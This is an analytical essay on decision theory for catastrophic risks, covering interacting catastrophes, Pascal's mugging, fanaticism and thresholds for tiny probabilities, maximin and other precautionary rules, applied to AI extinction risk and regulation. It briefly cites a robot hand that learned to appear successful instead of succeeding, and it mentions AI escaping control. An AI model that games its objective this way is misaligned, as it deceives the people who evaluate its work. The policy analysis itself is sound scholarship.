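Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that assessing each catastrophe separately can lead to the wrong choice. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption today and 35 percent at that date, and risk aversion is 2.

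- If only one catastrophe threatened, preventing it would be worth 33 percent of consumption. People should not pay 35 percent.
- When both threaten, preventing one is worth 40 percent, because the other will leave people poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable. Now they should pay.
- Once they have prevented one, the other is the only threat left. Preventing it is again worth just 33 percent of what they still have, so they should stop.

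Suppose one of these is a climate disaster and the other an AI disaster that ruins the economy without killing anyone. Assessed separately, each would be worth preventing, since 40 percent is more than 35, but a government should pay to prevent only one. If preventing the climate disaster cost slightly less, the government should choose that one, even though preventing the AI disaster would also be worthwhile on its own.

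Starting with the most important catastrophe can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, preventing catastrophe A is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs 33 percent. Preventing either B or C is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. A government that could prevent only one should choose A, but one that could prevent more would do best to prevent B and C but not A. So even if an AI catastrophe were the most valuable one to prevent, it might not belong in the best combination.

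Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven hazards, using figures they describe as very rough. They gave a climate catastrophe a 0.4 percent annual chance and an average loss of 20 percent of consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, the best plan prevents every hazard except climate change and earthquakes. At 4, it includes climate change but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes, because higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare, severe losses. AI was not on their list, but higher risk aversion would probably also raise the priority of preventing a rare, severe AI disaster, at least if it only destroyed wealth.

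In Martin and Pindyck's model, one threat makes it more valuable to prevent another because the survivors will be poorer. Extinction would have the opposite effect because it leaves no survivors. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone before the worst warming arrives, the expected benefit of preventing that warming falls by 10 percent. A badly damaged climate would also make survival worth somewhat less, which slightly weakens the case for spending on AI safety.

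These interactions matter mainly when the projects are large. If preventing one catastrophe is worth 1 percent of consumption, the benefits of preventing a second have to exceed its costs by only about 1 percent at a risk aversion of 2. But many small projects can add up. When each is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, the best number to fund is 17 at a risk aversion of 2, but only six at a risk aversion of 4. The $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI is about 0.003 percent of US GDP, so a government could approve it without reconsidering its climate policy. It would have to reconsider that policy before spending the 15.8 percent of GDP in Jones's baseline.

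## Should very small chances of vast losses be ignored?

Weitzman's expected losses became infinite because the harm in his worst cases grew faster than their probability shrank. A single threat can cause a similar problem. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. Even 3^^^3, which is vastly smaller than the stranger's number, is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

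The stranger is almost certainly lying. But adding an arrow makes the number of victims incomparably larger and the story only slightly less believable, so the expected loss from refusing remains enormous. Yudkowsky would keep the five dollars but could not say what rule justified it. He worried that an AI strictly following the calculation would pay.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 10^18 extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10^16, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over. The mugging involves no infinite values, unlike Pascal's wager, to which Richards and colleagues compared the case for prioritizing AI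 extinction.

Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable, as he does when the mugger offers money. But this protects him from every offer only if his trust falls at least as fast as the promises grow. He could also suspect that the mugger will do the opposite of what he says. Yudkowsky answers that the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly, because any difference in their probabilities, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would still determine Pascal's choice.

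The same problem arises without a mugger. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen compares a charity that will certainly save one life with others that offer a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000, and so on down to a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27. Each gamble saves ten lives in expectation, so someone who maximizes expected value would choose any of them over the certain rescue. *Fanaticism* is the view that any chance of a large enough value, however tiny the chance, can outweigh a certain, modest one. Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no ceiling on value has to accept fanaticism.

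### The devil's trades

Fanaticism is harder to reject than it seems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the chance by 0.999.

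| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such choices must do one of three things:

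- **Accept recklessness**, their name for something very close to fanaticism, and take the final ticket.
- **Accept timidity**, and at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of a prize no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- **Give up transitivity**, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

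Beckstead and Thomas find timidity less plausible for saving lives than for gaining years of life, which might eventually stop adding much. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. Engineers redesign it to save 10,000, except that in one of every hundred cases where the old machine would have worked, the new one saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. They then make 999 more changes of the same kind, each multiplying the usual number saved by ten and lowering the number saved in the bad case by one.

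The final machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original. But a timid rule can imply that it is no better, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to 9.9 percent.

The most natural reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit. If so, the value of helping people would depend on how close the universe already was to that limit. Ending extreme poverty for hundreds of millions of people could be almost worthless if enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago.

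### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option. His main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He concludes that funding the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, although he admits that this conflicts with his own intuition.

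He gives several reasons to distrust that intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In others, many respondents judged an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one, and people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to doubt people's feelings about a 1 percent risk, but they don't show that people are wrong to reject a gamble with a 1-in-10^100 chance of success.

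Wilkinson considers the argument from small trades his weakest, since a reader might refuse one of the trades. He puts more weight on how odd it is to let distant events affect our choices. Kosonen sets out a version of this argument, which is easiest to follow with invented figures.

Suppose one option guarantees one happy life, while a gamble has a 19 percent chance of producing ten and otherwise produces none. A distant planet, which nobody here can affect, will have no happy lives in exactly the cases where the gamble pays off. Otherwise it will have between one and nine, and each of those numbers has an overall probability of 9 percent. The table gives the chance of each combined total for the two places.

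| Total happy lives | With the guaranteed life | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |

The gamble shifts ten percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is better for the two places together. If a planet we cannot affect should make no difference to our choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one certain life, and so is any smaller chance of a correspondingly larger number of lives.

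Kosonen also shows why the argument for fanaticism is not decisive. In the *St. Petersburg game*, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and creates 2 lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. A version that always creates one life fewer is plainly worse. Yet one can link two copies of each game, one here and one on the distant planet, so that both pairs give the same chances of the same totals. The principles behind the argument then contradict each other, which makes them less secure than they first appear, though a fanatic can still apply them to choices with a finite number of outcomes.

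### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should neglect very small probabilities. The probability below which a risk is treated as zero is now called a *de minimis threshold*. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends such a threshold, arguing that people who always maximize expected utility can, with high probability, end up needlessly "poor and on death's door."

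Monton's main argument, as Wilkinson reports it, is that we live only once. A gambler who could repeat a long shot often enough would eventually win, but nobody lives that long. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so some of their long shots will succeed. This is a fair reply when the gambles succeed or fail independently, but it is weaker for AI, because every project to prevent extinction affects the same event, which can happen at most once.

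Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, gives a different reason for ignoring very small chances. Nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets us ignore outcomes with zero probability should also let us ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that this new limit would need its own margin of error, and so would each later one, until we could ignore every outcome.

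The threshold is also hard to set. If it were one in a million, a 1-in-999,999 chance of everyone's death would count as about 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1-in-1,000,001 chance would count as none. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who assigns a possibility zero probability will refuse every bet on it. With a threshold of one in a million, that person would not pay a cent for a 1-in-2-million chance of $1 billion, which is worth $500 on average.

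Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people describe it. Someone could divide a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI into 20,000 detailed scenarios, each specifying a company, a date and a method. If each had a probability of 1 in 2 million, all of them would fall below the threshold, although together they make up the whole risk. Dividing a risk into short periods has the same effect. A one-in-a-million chance of death each day seems negligible, but over 80 years it adds up to almost 3 percent.

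Beckstead and Thomas describe, but do not endorse, a better version called *tail discounting*. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes, up to some small total probability, except to break ties. Splitting one disaster into thousands of variants no longer causes it to be ignored, because the variants stay together in the ranking. Pruss (2022) instead proposes trimming the extremes, so that an outcome beyond the cut-off counts only as much as one at the cut-off. He thinks this can help with the objection that small risks add up over a long run. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of discounting either gives verdicts much like the fanatic's or produces circular preferences.

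Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues, more practically, that some probabilities can be ignored because the evidence is too coarse to distinguish them from zero. In the mugger case, Pascal has no evidence that 1 in 10^16 is a better estimate than 1 in 10^20, yet whether he should pay depends on which one he uses.

Philosophers also disagree about how worrying such paradoxes are. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, responds to Beckstead and Thomas that people can stop using formal decision theory when enormous values make it give bad results. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a middle position, on which a rational person may lean toward or away from fanaticism but may not adopt the most sweeping form of either. On both views, an official could refuse the mugger without a complete theory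 of why.

### A large risk and a small reduction

People now call almost any argument that combines low probabilities with high stakes "Pascal's mugging", a habit that *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes. Applying the label to AI conflates the chance of catastrophe, which many experts put at several percent, with the amount a particular policy would change that chance, which may be tiny.

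Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 5 percent and a policy lowers it to 4.9999 percent. That reduction of one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, without counting future generations. The policy will almost certainly make no difference, but the 5 percent risk it addresses is far above any plausible threshold for ignoring a risk.

A rule of ignoring unlikely outcomes would therefore not dismiss this policy, because extinction is a 5 percent possibility whether or not the government adopts it. To dismiss it, a skeptic would have to ignore small changes in probability. But if 50,000 policies each removed a separate one-in-a-million chance of extinction, together they would eliminate the 5 percent risk. A government that ignored each small change would adopt none of them, even if each cost only a dollar.

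Whether the policy is worth funding depends on its cost, as with any other policy. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that distributing bednets prevents the death of a young child for about $3,710. At that price, preventing 8,000 deaths would cost about $30 million. A donor who counted only the deaths of people now alive should prefer the AI policy to bednets only if it costs less than that. A US government that counted only its own 340 million citizens, and valued each life at $13.7 million, could justify spending up to $4.7 billion on the policy.

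The argument for reducing extinction risk becomes more like Pascal's mugging as the reduction gets smaller and it relies more on counting future generations. Suppose a five-dollar donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10^15. Counting only people alive today, saving a life this way costs $625,000, far more than with bednets. If the donor also counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the same five dollars saves ten lives in expectation. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, makes this point with a stranger in a pub who asks for a free pint and appeals to humanity's long-term future instead of to magic.

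### What if the several percent is speculation?

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still reject the 5 percent. Bostrom's mugger presses Pascal to name a probability, then multiplies it by an enormous prize. Much the same may be happening when a survey collects researchers' probabilities for an unprecedented event and an advocate multiplies the result by 8 billion. If no evidence distinguishes 5 percent from one in a million, the 5 percent can still be called speculative, even though it is much larger.

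The estimated reduction in risk is even less certain. Nobody could detect a change from 5 to 4.9999 percent, and a safety project might increase the danger. Suppose a project has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then only 1 in 50 million, or 160 lives, and the project saves more lives per dollar than bednets only if it costs less than about $600,000.

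These are strong reasons to demand evidence, but they do not make the argument a case of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, the mugger can answer any doubt by promising more, so doubt never gives Pascal grounds to refuse. Here, the number of people alive is fixed. Someone who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller can divide the expected benefit by a hundred, and an advocate cannot restore it by claiming that more lives are at stake. The table assumes a policy that removes one part in 50,000 of the risk, however large the risk is.

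| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved | Cost of saving as many with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | $30 million |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | 608 | $2.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | $59,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.16 | $600 |

A skeptic who accepts the last row can reject almost any policy of this kind without a special rule for small probabilities, but only if the advocate leaves out the far future. An advocate who counts future generations can answer doubts about the probability by assuming that humanity will last longer or spread further, much as the mugger raises his offer.

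There is also more evidence about AI than about the mugger's magic. Engineers have watched systems learn to appear successful instead of succeeding, as the robot hand did, and can study how often this happens in more capable systems. Such evidence cannot establish a figure of 5 percent, but it gives people a reason to take the danger more seriously than the opposite possibility. Pascal has no such reason to think the mugger is more likely to reward people who pay than people who refuse.

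### Seatbelts, aircraft and votes

People accept some small risks and guard against others. In *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis notes that a car might kill someone who walks to the shops, but it would be absurd to stay at home and run out of toilet paper. Yet most people wear a seatbelt, although a crash is very unlikely on any one journey. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use such habits to argue that it isn't fanatical to act on small probabilities. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seatbelts but denies that they justify large sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds, because wearing a seatbelt is a very small sacrifice, and doing so on every trip reduces a much larger lifetime risk.

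Aircraft safety also depends on adding up small risks. Suppose a fault would crash one flight in 100 million. A passenger could reasonably ignore it, but if airlines make 40 million flights a year with 150 people on each, the fault will kill about 60 people a year on average. A regulator who orders a repair can be fairly sure of saving lives within a decade or two. Nobody can be that sure that a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction will save anyone, because there is only one humanity.

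Voting is a closer comparison. An election happens once, either side may have a good chance of winning, and a single vote changes that chance very slightly. Suppose one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would benefit each of 330 million people by $100. The vote is then worth $3,300 to the country on average, although it will almost certainly change nothing. But many people vote out of duty or loyalty, without making this calculation. Voting also usually takes no more than a few hours, so people's willingness to vote doesn't show that they would give up a year's income for the same odds.

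## When should policy guard against the worst case?

The arguments about tiny probabilities assume that somebody can estimate those probabilities. If nobody has a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, a government cannot calculate the expected value of allowing or restricting AI. Some economists and philosophers think it should then instead use a decision rule that needs only a list of possible outcomes and a rough idea of how good or bad each would be.

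### Three rules that need no probabilities

Suppose a government can either restrict advanced AI or continue developing it. AI may turn out to be safe or dangerous, and nobody knows how likely either is. The invented numbers below show how good or bad each result would be.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 5 | 0 |
| Press on | 100 | −1,000 |

Under *maximin*, the government compares only the worst outcomes, 0 and −1,000, and restricts AI. It would do so even if pressing on could yield a million.

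*Minimax regret* also counts missed gains. Regret is the gap between what the government gets and the best it could have got in the same circumstances. If AI is safe, restricting it yields 5 instead of 100, a regret of 95. If AI is dangerous, pressing on yields −1,000 instead of 0, a regret of 1,000. The government chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it again restricts AI.

The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives weight to both the worst and the best outcome. If α is the weight on the worst, an option's score is

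α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome.

This rule is the same as maximin when α is 1, and counts only the best outcome when α is 0. Restricting AI scores 5(1 − α), and pressing on scores 100(1 − α) − 1,000α. Pressing on therefore scores higher only if α is below 95/1,095, or about 0.087.

In this simple case α works just like a probability. Someone who maximized expected value would also press on only if the chance of danger were below 8.7 percent. But α expresses how cautious the government wants to be, and no evidence could show 0.05 to be a better value than 0.1.

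Another proposal is to treat every outcome as equally likely. If the two outcomes are "AI is safe" and "AI is dangerous", the chance of danger is 50 percent, and the government would restrict AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this assumption arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. The result can also depend on how an analyst divides the outcomes. If the analyst split "AI is safe" into eleven outcomes, the chance of danger would fall to 8.3 percent (1 in 12), and the government would not restrict AI.

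### When restricting AI is dangerous too

Now suppose that only advanced AI could stop a possible future pandemic, and that the pandemic, if not stopped, would also score −1,000. Restricting AI then yields 5 at best and −1,000 at worst. Maximin ranks restricting AI and pressing on equally. Under the Hurwicz rule, the two worst outcomes cancel out, so pressing on ranks higher at every α below 1.

Under minimax regret, the better choice also changes to pressing on with AI. If the pandemic strikes and AI is safe, a government that restricted AI gets −1,000 when it could have had 100. Its regret is 1,100, which is larger than the regret of 1,000 it risks by pressing on.

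None of these results depends on how likely the pandemic is. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and the pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance of striking. Restricting AI has an expected value of about 3.5, compared with −10 for pressing on. A government using the Hurwicz rule would still press on, because under that rule a remote danger cancels out a much more likely one. Officials often know at least roughly which of two disasters is more likely, and it would be a mistake to ignore that knowledge.

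### Farber's version for catastrophes

In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) adapts the Hurwicz rule to catastrophes and calls it the *α-precautionary principle*. It applies when experts have several models of a hazard but cannot tell which is right. An official works out the expected result under each model, then takes a weighted average of the worst and the best, where α sets the weights. If one model gives an expected harm of $1 billion and another gives $10 billion, an α of 0.5 gives a weighted average of $5.5 billion.

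The official has to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. Farber likes the method partly because politicians and the public can understand these questions, whereas technical analysis can hide the same value judgments. The White House budget office could set a standard α for all agencies and check any departures from it.

For climate change, Farber imagines a very optimistic official who gives the worst case a weight (α) of 0.01 and thinks warming might bring a benefit of $1 trillion. Farber values the worst case, the end of civilization, at a loss of $1,000 trillion. Doing nothing counts as a loss of 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion, so even this official should support large investments in cutting emissions.

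The $1,000 trillion figure seems to be a mistake, because the estimate Farber takes from Nordhaus is $10^16, or $10,000 trillion. With that estimate, the loss is $99 trillion. The correction strengthens Farber's case for action, but it also shows a weakness in the method, since making the worst case ten times as bad makes the calculated loss about eleven times as large.

Farber recommends less caution for nanotechnology, the engineering of very small particles and devices, because it could bring great benefits such as cancer treatments and clean water. He supports safety research and limits on public exposure, but not a halt to development. AI has both a catastrophic worst case and very large possible benefits, so the choice of α matters a great deal.

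The choice of models can matter even more. In the invented example without the pandemic, pressing on has an expected value of about 96 if the chance of danger is 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, and 67 if it is 3 percent, the AI experts' figure. Both values are far above the 5 that restriction can yield, so the government should press on whatever its α. But if it also admits Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent as a plausible model, it should press on only if α is below about 0.084, so one forecaster's view can decide the outcome for any fairly cautious government.

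### What Sunstein and Gardiner require

Sunstein has long criticized strong forms of the precautionary principle. He argues that regulation, inaction and everything in between carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids every choice. But in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepted weaker versions, under which a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two principles. The first calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. The second says that if a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size and likelihood, they should spend money now to keep the ability to prevent it later, which Sunstein calls buying an "option".

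In the AI example, the government might pay 2 for tests that would reveal any danger in time to stop. The result would be 98 if AI is safe and −2 if it is not. Under the Hurwicz rule, testing beats both pressing on and restricting AI at any α between 0.002 and 0.979. Under maximin, the government would still restrict AI, giving up a possible 98 to avoid losing 2.

Sunstein objects to maximin for much the same reason. In an early abstract, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, which the published version of *Maximin* softens to "not a good idea." He nevertheless lists four conditions under which the rule can be attractive:

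- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that removing it passes a cost-benefit test.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
- The probabilities have a fat tail, so very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

The first two conditions do not require a new decision rule, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify removing the danger. A fat tail does not require one either if analysts know its shape. The distinctive case for maximin therefore comes from the third condition, the subject of Sunstein's 2024 essay.

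The essay builds on a 2006 paper by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) describes that paper as seminal. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options, the first leading to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A sensible person who knew nothing about the odds would choose the second. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, the first might be better.

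Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to argue for principles of justice that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. They are close to the ones Sunstein reaches in 2024:

| | Gardiner | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | No reliable ones | None available |
| Worst case | Unacceptable | Much worse than the worst case of the alternative |
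| Cost of caution | People care little about the gains they give up | No extremely significant losses, and no huge difference in possible gains |
| Plausibility | The threat must be realistic | No separate condition |

Gardiner's condition about gains is the stricter one. Sunstein worries that it makes the rule trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Real precautions usually cost much more, so he wants regulators to compare how much worse the worst case is with how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often make a rough comparison without probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a country that could easily bear the loss should allow the technology.

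Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met his conditions. Sunstein replies that the crops now look like a badly outdated example, and so does nuclear power, to which Jon Elster applied maximin in 1983. Both cases suggest that people can easily overestimate the dangers of a new technology or underestimate what they would lose without it.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

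AI partly meets the condition that the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. But he thinks completely unknown probabilities are rare, and regulators can usually give at least a range.

A range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall. In the original AI example, the government should proceed if every credible estimate of the danger is below 8.7 percent and restrict AI if every one is above it. The range fails to settle the decision only if it includes 8.7 percent. It may well do so, since the median and mean answers in Grace and colleagues' survey were 5 and 16.2 percent.

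Extinction plainly meets Gardiner's requirement that the outcome be unacceptable. Sunstein's version is harder to satisfy because it depends on what might happen if governments restrict AI. If the worst result of restriction is more poverty and disease than necessary, extinction from AI is far worse. If the worst result is an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, the two are equally bad. It would be sensible to distinguish them by likelihood, since the superforecasters thought extinction from AI 38 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, but maximin is supposed to work without probabilities.

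Whether the condition about costs is met depends on the precaution. A permanent ban on advanced AI fails it, because people care a lot about the longer lives and cures that AI might bring. Sunstein himself says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Safety tests, better monitoring or a short delay would sacrifice much less and could meet the condition. So it makes little sense to ask whether maximin applies to AI as a whole.

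Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. Evidence like the robot-hand experiment gives the threat from AI some basis in reality, although it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed a Californian AI safety bill, therefore went too far when it spoke of "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

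Sunstein concludes that strong measures to protect against an AI catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

His own argument includes reasons to hesitate before guarding against the worst case. A government that paid to eliminate each of 20 possible catastrophes might have nothing left for lesser hazards with a 90 percent chance of happening. He also warns that regulation can prevent "miracles", which are extraordinarily good outcomes of unknown probability. Excessive precautions would be easy to accept if they were only tests and monitoring, but much harder to accept if they included a ban that deprived people of decades of life.

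### Phillips-Robins's case against maximin

Phillips-Robins, who denies that deep uncertainty prevents policymakers from using probabilities, also rejects maximin. One of his arguments concerns betting. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI causes a catastrophe this century, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so this person is certain to lose 20 cents. Economists call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. People are safe from one only if the prices they accept for bets follow the rules of probability.

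One objection is that people can refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that governments cannot, because doing nothing about a risk is also a bet. But the argument shows only that a government's probabilities should be consistent with one another, not which ones are right or that they have to be precise. For example, someone who would buy the first ticket only for less than 1 cent, and sell it only for more than 20 cents, could also avoid a certain loss.

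Phillips-Robins's practical objections are stronger. He imagines a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious safety problem that the trials missed. Under maximin, the regulator must reject it. Even if the problem harmed 5 million people, the expected number harmed would be only 50.

Economists have similarly objected that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known probabilities, while he defends the rule only where probabilities are unknown. His reply answers the drug example, where experts can estimate the chance of a problem, but it is less convincing for AI, where a range of estimates exists.

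Phillips-Robins also objects that maximin often gives no guidance, because no policy completely removes the worst outcome. A government facing a possible pandemic has many ways to make one less likely but none to rule it out. If the AI tests might miss a danger, the worst result of testing is −1,002, which is the catastrophe plus the cost of the tests. The worst result of proceeding without them is −1,000. Maximin therefore favors skipping the tests, even if they would catch 99 dangers in 100.

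Under the Hurwicz rule, a government would also wrongly skip the tests, because skipping them has both the better worst case and the better best case. Under minimax regret, it would run them, because a government that tests can regret at most the 2 it spent, while one that skips the tests could regret a catastrophe that testing would have prevented.

Farber's version also handles this case well, because it compares expected results. If the tests catch nine in ten dangers, they are worth their cost whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.2 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and the experts' 3 percent are both above that threshold. But Farber's version requires a probability from each model, so it still has to meet Phillips-Robins's demand for numbers.

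Gardiner's plausibility condition also seems to require probability estimates. Phillips-Robins argues that a regulator must estimate how likely threats are to decide which ones are realistic, and might as well then use those estimates in a cost-benefit analysis. This goes a little too far, because a regulator may be confident that the chance of a disaster is above one in a million without knowing whether it is 0.1 or 10 percent. Knowing that much is enough to call the threat realistic, but perhaps not to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

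Phillips-Robins would begin with cost-benefit analysis but also require officials to explain in writing how a policy is supposed to work, without relying on the numbers alone. This is mainly a safeguard against policies justified by very small, uncertain probabilities of enormous benefits. The explanation should expose weak assumptions and make it easier for outside experts and Congress to challenge them. He also proposed that agencies report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, including experts' estimates and the uncertainty around them.

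Such explanations would help people judge a policy, but they don't replace a decision rule. Two officials could accept the same account of how AI might escape control and still disagree about whether to restrict it, if one put the probability above 8.7 percent and the other put it below. They would then need some way to settle the disagreement.

### Can precaution be made consistent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable principles of choice. Defenders of the precautionary principle replied that his proofs did not cover the cases where precaution matters most, when people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the values. Stewart (2025) extends the proofs to such cases in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

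Two invented AI policies illustrate the first conflict. Policy A has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction and a 1 percent chance of causing a global collapse that some people survive. Policy B has a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance of collapse. Each has a 3 percent total chance of catastrophe. Under one version of the precautionary principle, we should reject the policy more likely to cause a catastrophe, and rule out neither if the chances are equal. But B is clearly better, because it makes extinction, the worse catastrophe, less likely.

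Supporters of that version can fix this problem by choosing the less severe risk when the overall chances of catastrophe are equal. Stewart acknowledges that they might not accept the part about equal chances.

The second conflict is more important. Suppose a government always rejects a policy that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe, as long as neither risk is negligible. If an increase from 1 to 2 percent is sufficient, no benefit could justify it, not even a cure for every disease. Anyone who thinks some benefit could justify such an increase has to give up the principle, and Stewart's proof requires only one such case.

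The two assumptions contradict each other almost directly, so the proof doesn't show which is wrong. Still, supporters of strict precaution cannot avoid the conflict by saying that the probabilities are vague or the values are hard to compare, and they have to defend the claim that no benefit is ever large enough.

Stewart also describes a compromise with two steps. The government first keeps only the options that are best under at least one credible set of probabilities. From those, it chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest.

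Suppose credible estimates of the danger in the original AI example run from 1 to 20 percent. At 1 percent, pressing on is worth 89 and restriction about 5. At 20 percent, they are worth −120 and 4. Each option is best under some estimate, so the first step removes neither. The government then compares their lowest values, −120 and 4, and restricts AI. If the estimates ran only from 0.38 to 3 percent, pressing on would be best throughout and the first step would remove restriction.

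This rule is more sensible for AI than maximin, because it uses whatever is known about the probabilities and calls for caution only when credible estimates disagree about what to do. The government still has to decide which estimates are credible. If it accepted every forecaster's estimate, the most pessimistic one would usually determine the result.

Other philosophers reverse the order, so a government first avoids catastrophe and then maximizes expected value among the remaining options. In the original example, the government would restrict AI even if the danger were very small, which brings back the problem of ignoring large benefits.

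### Does international law already require precaution?

Some legal scholars think governments are legally required to take precautions. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle has become a general one in international law, because treaties and courts have since applied similar reasoning to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the ordinary duty of care that states owe when there are "plausible indications of potential risks."

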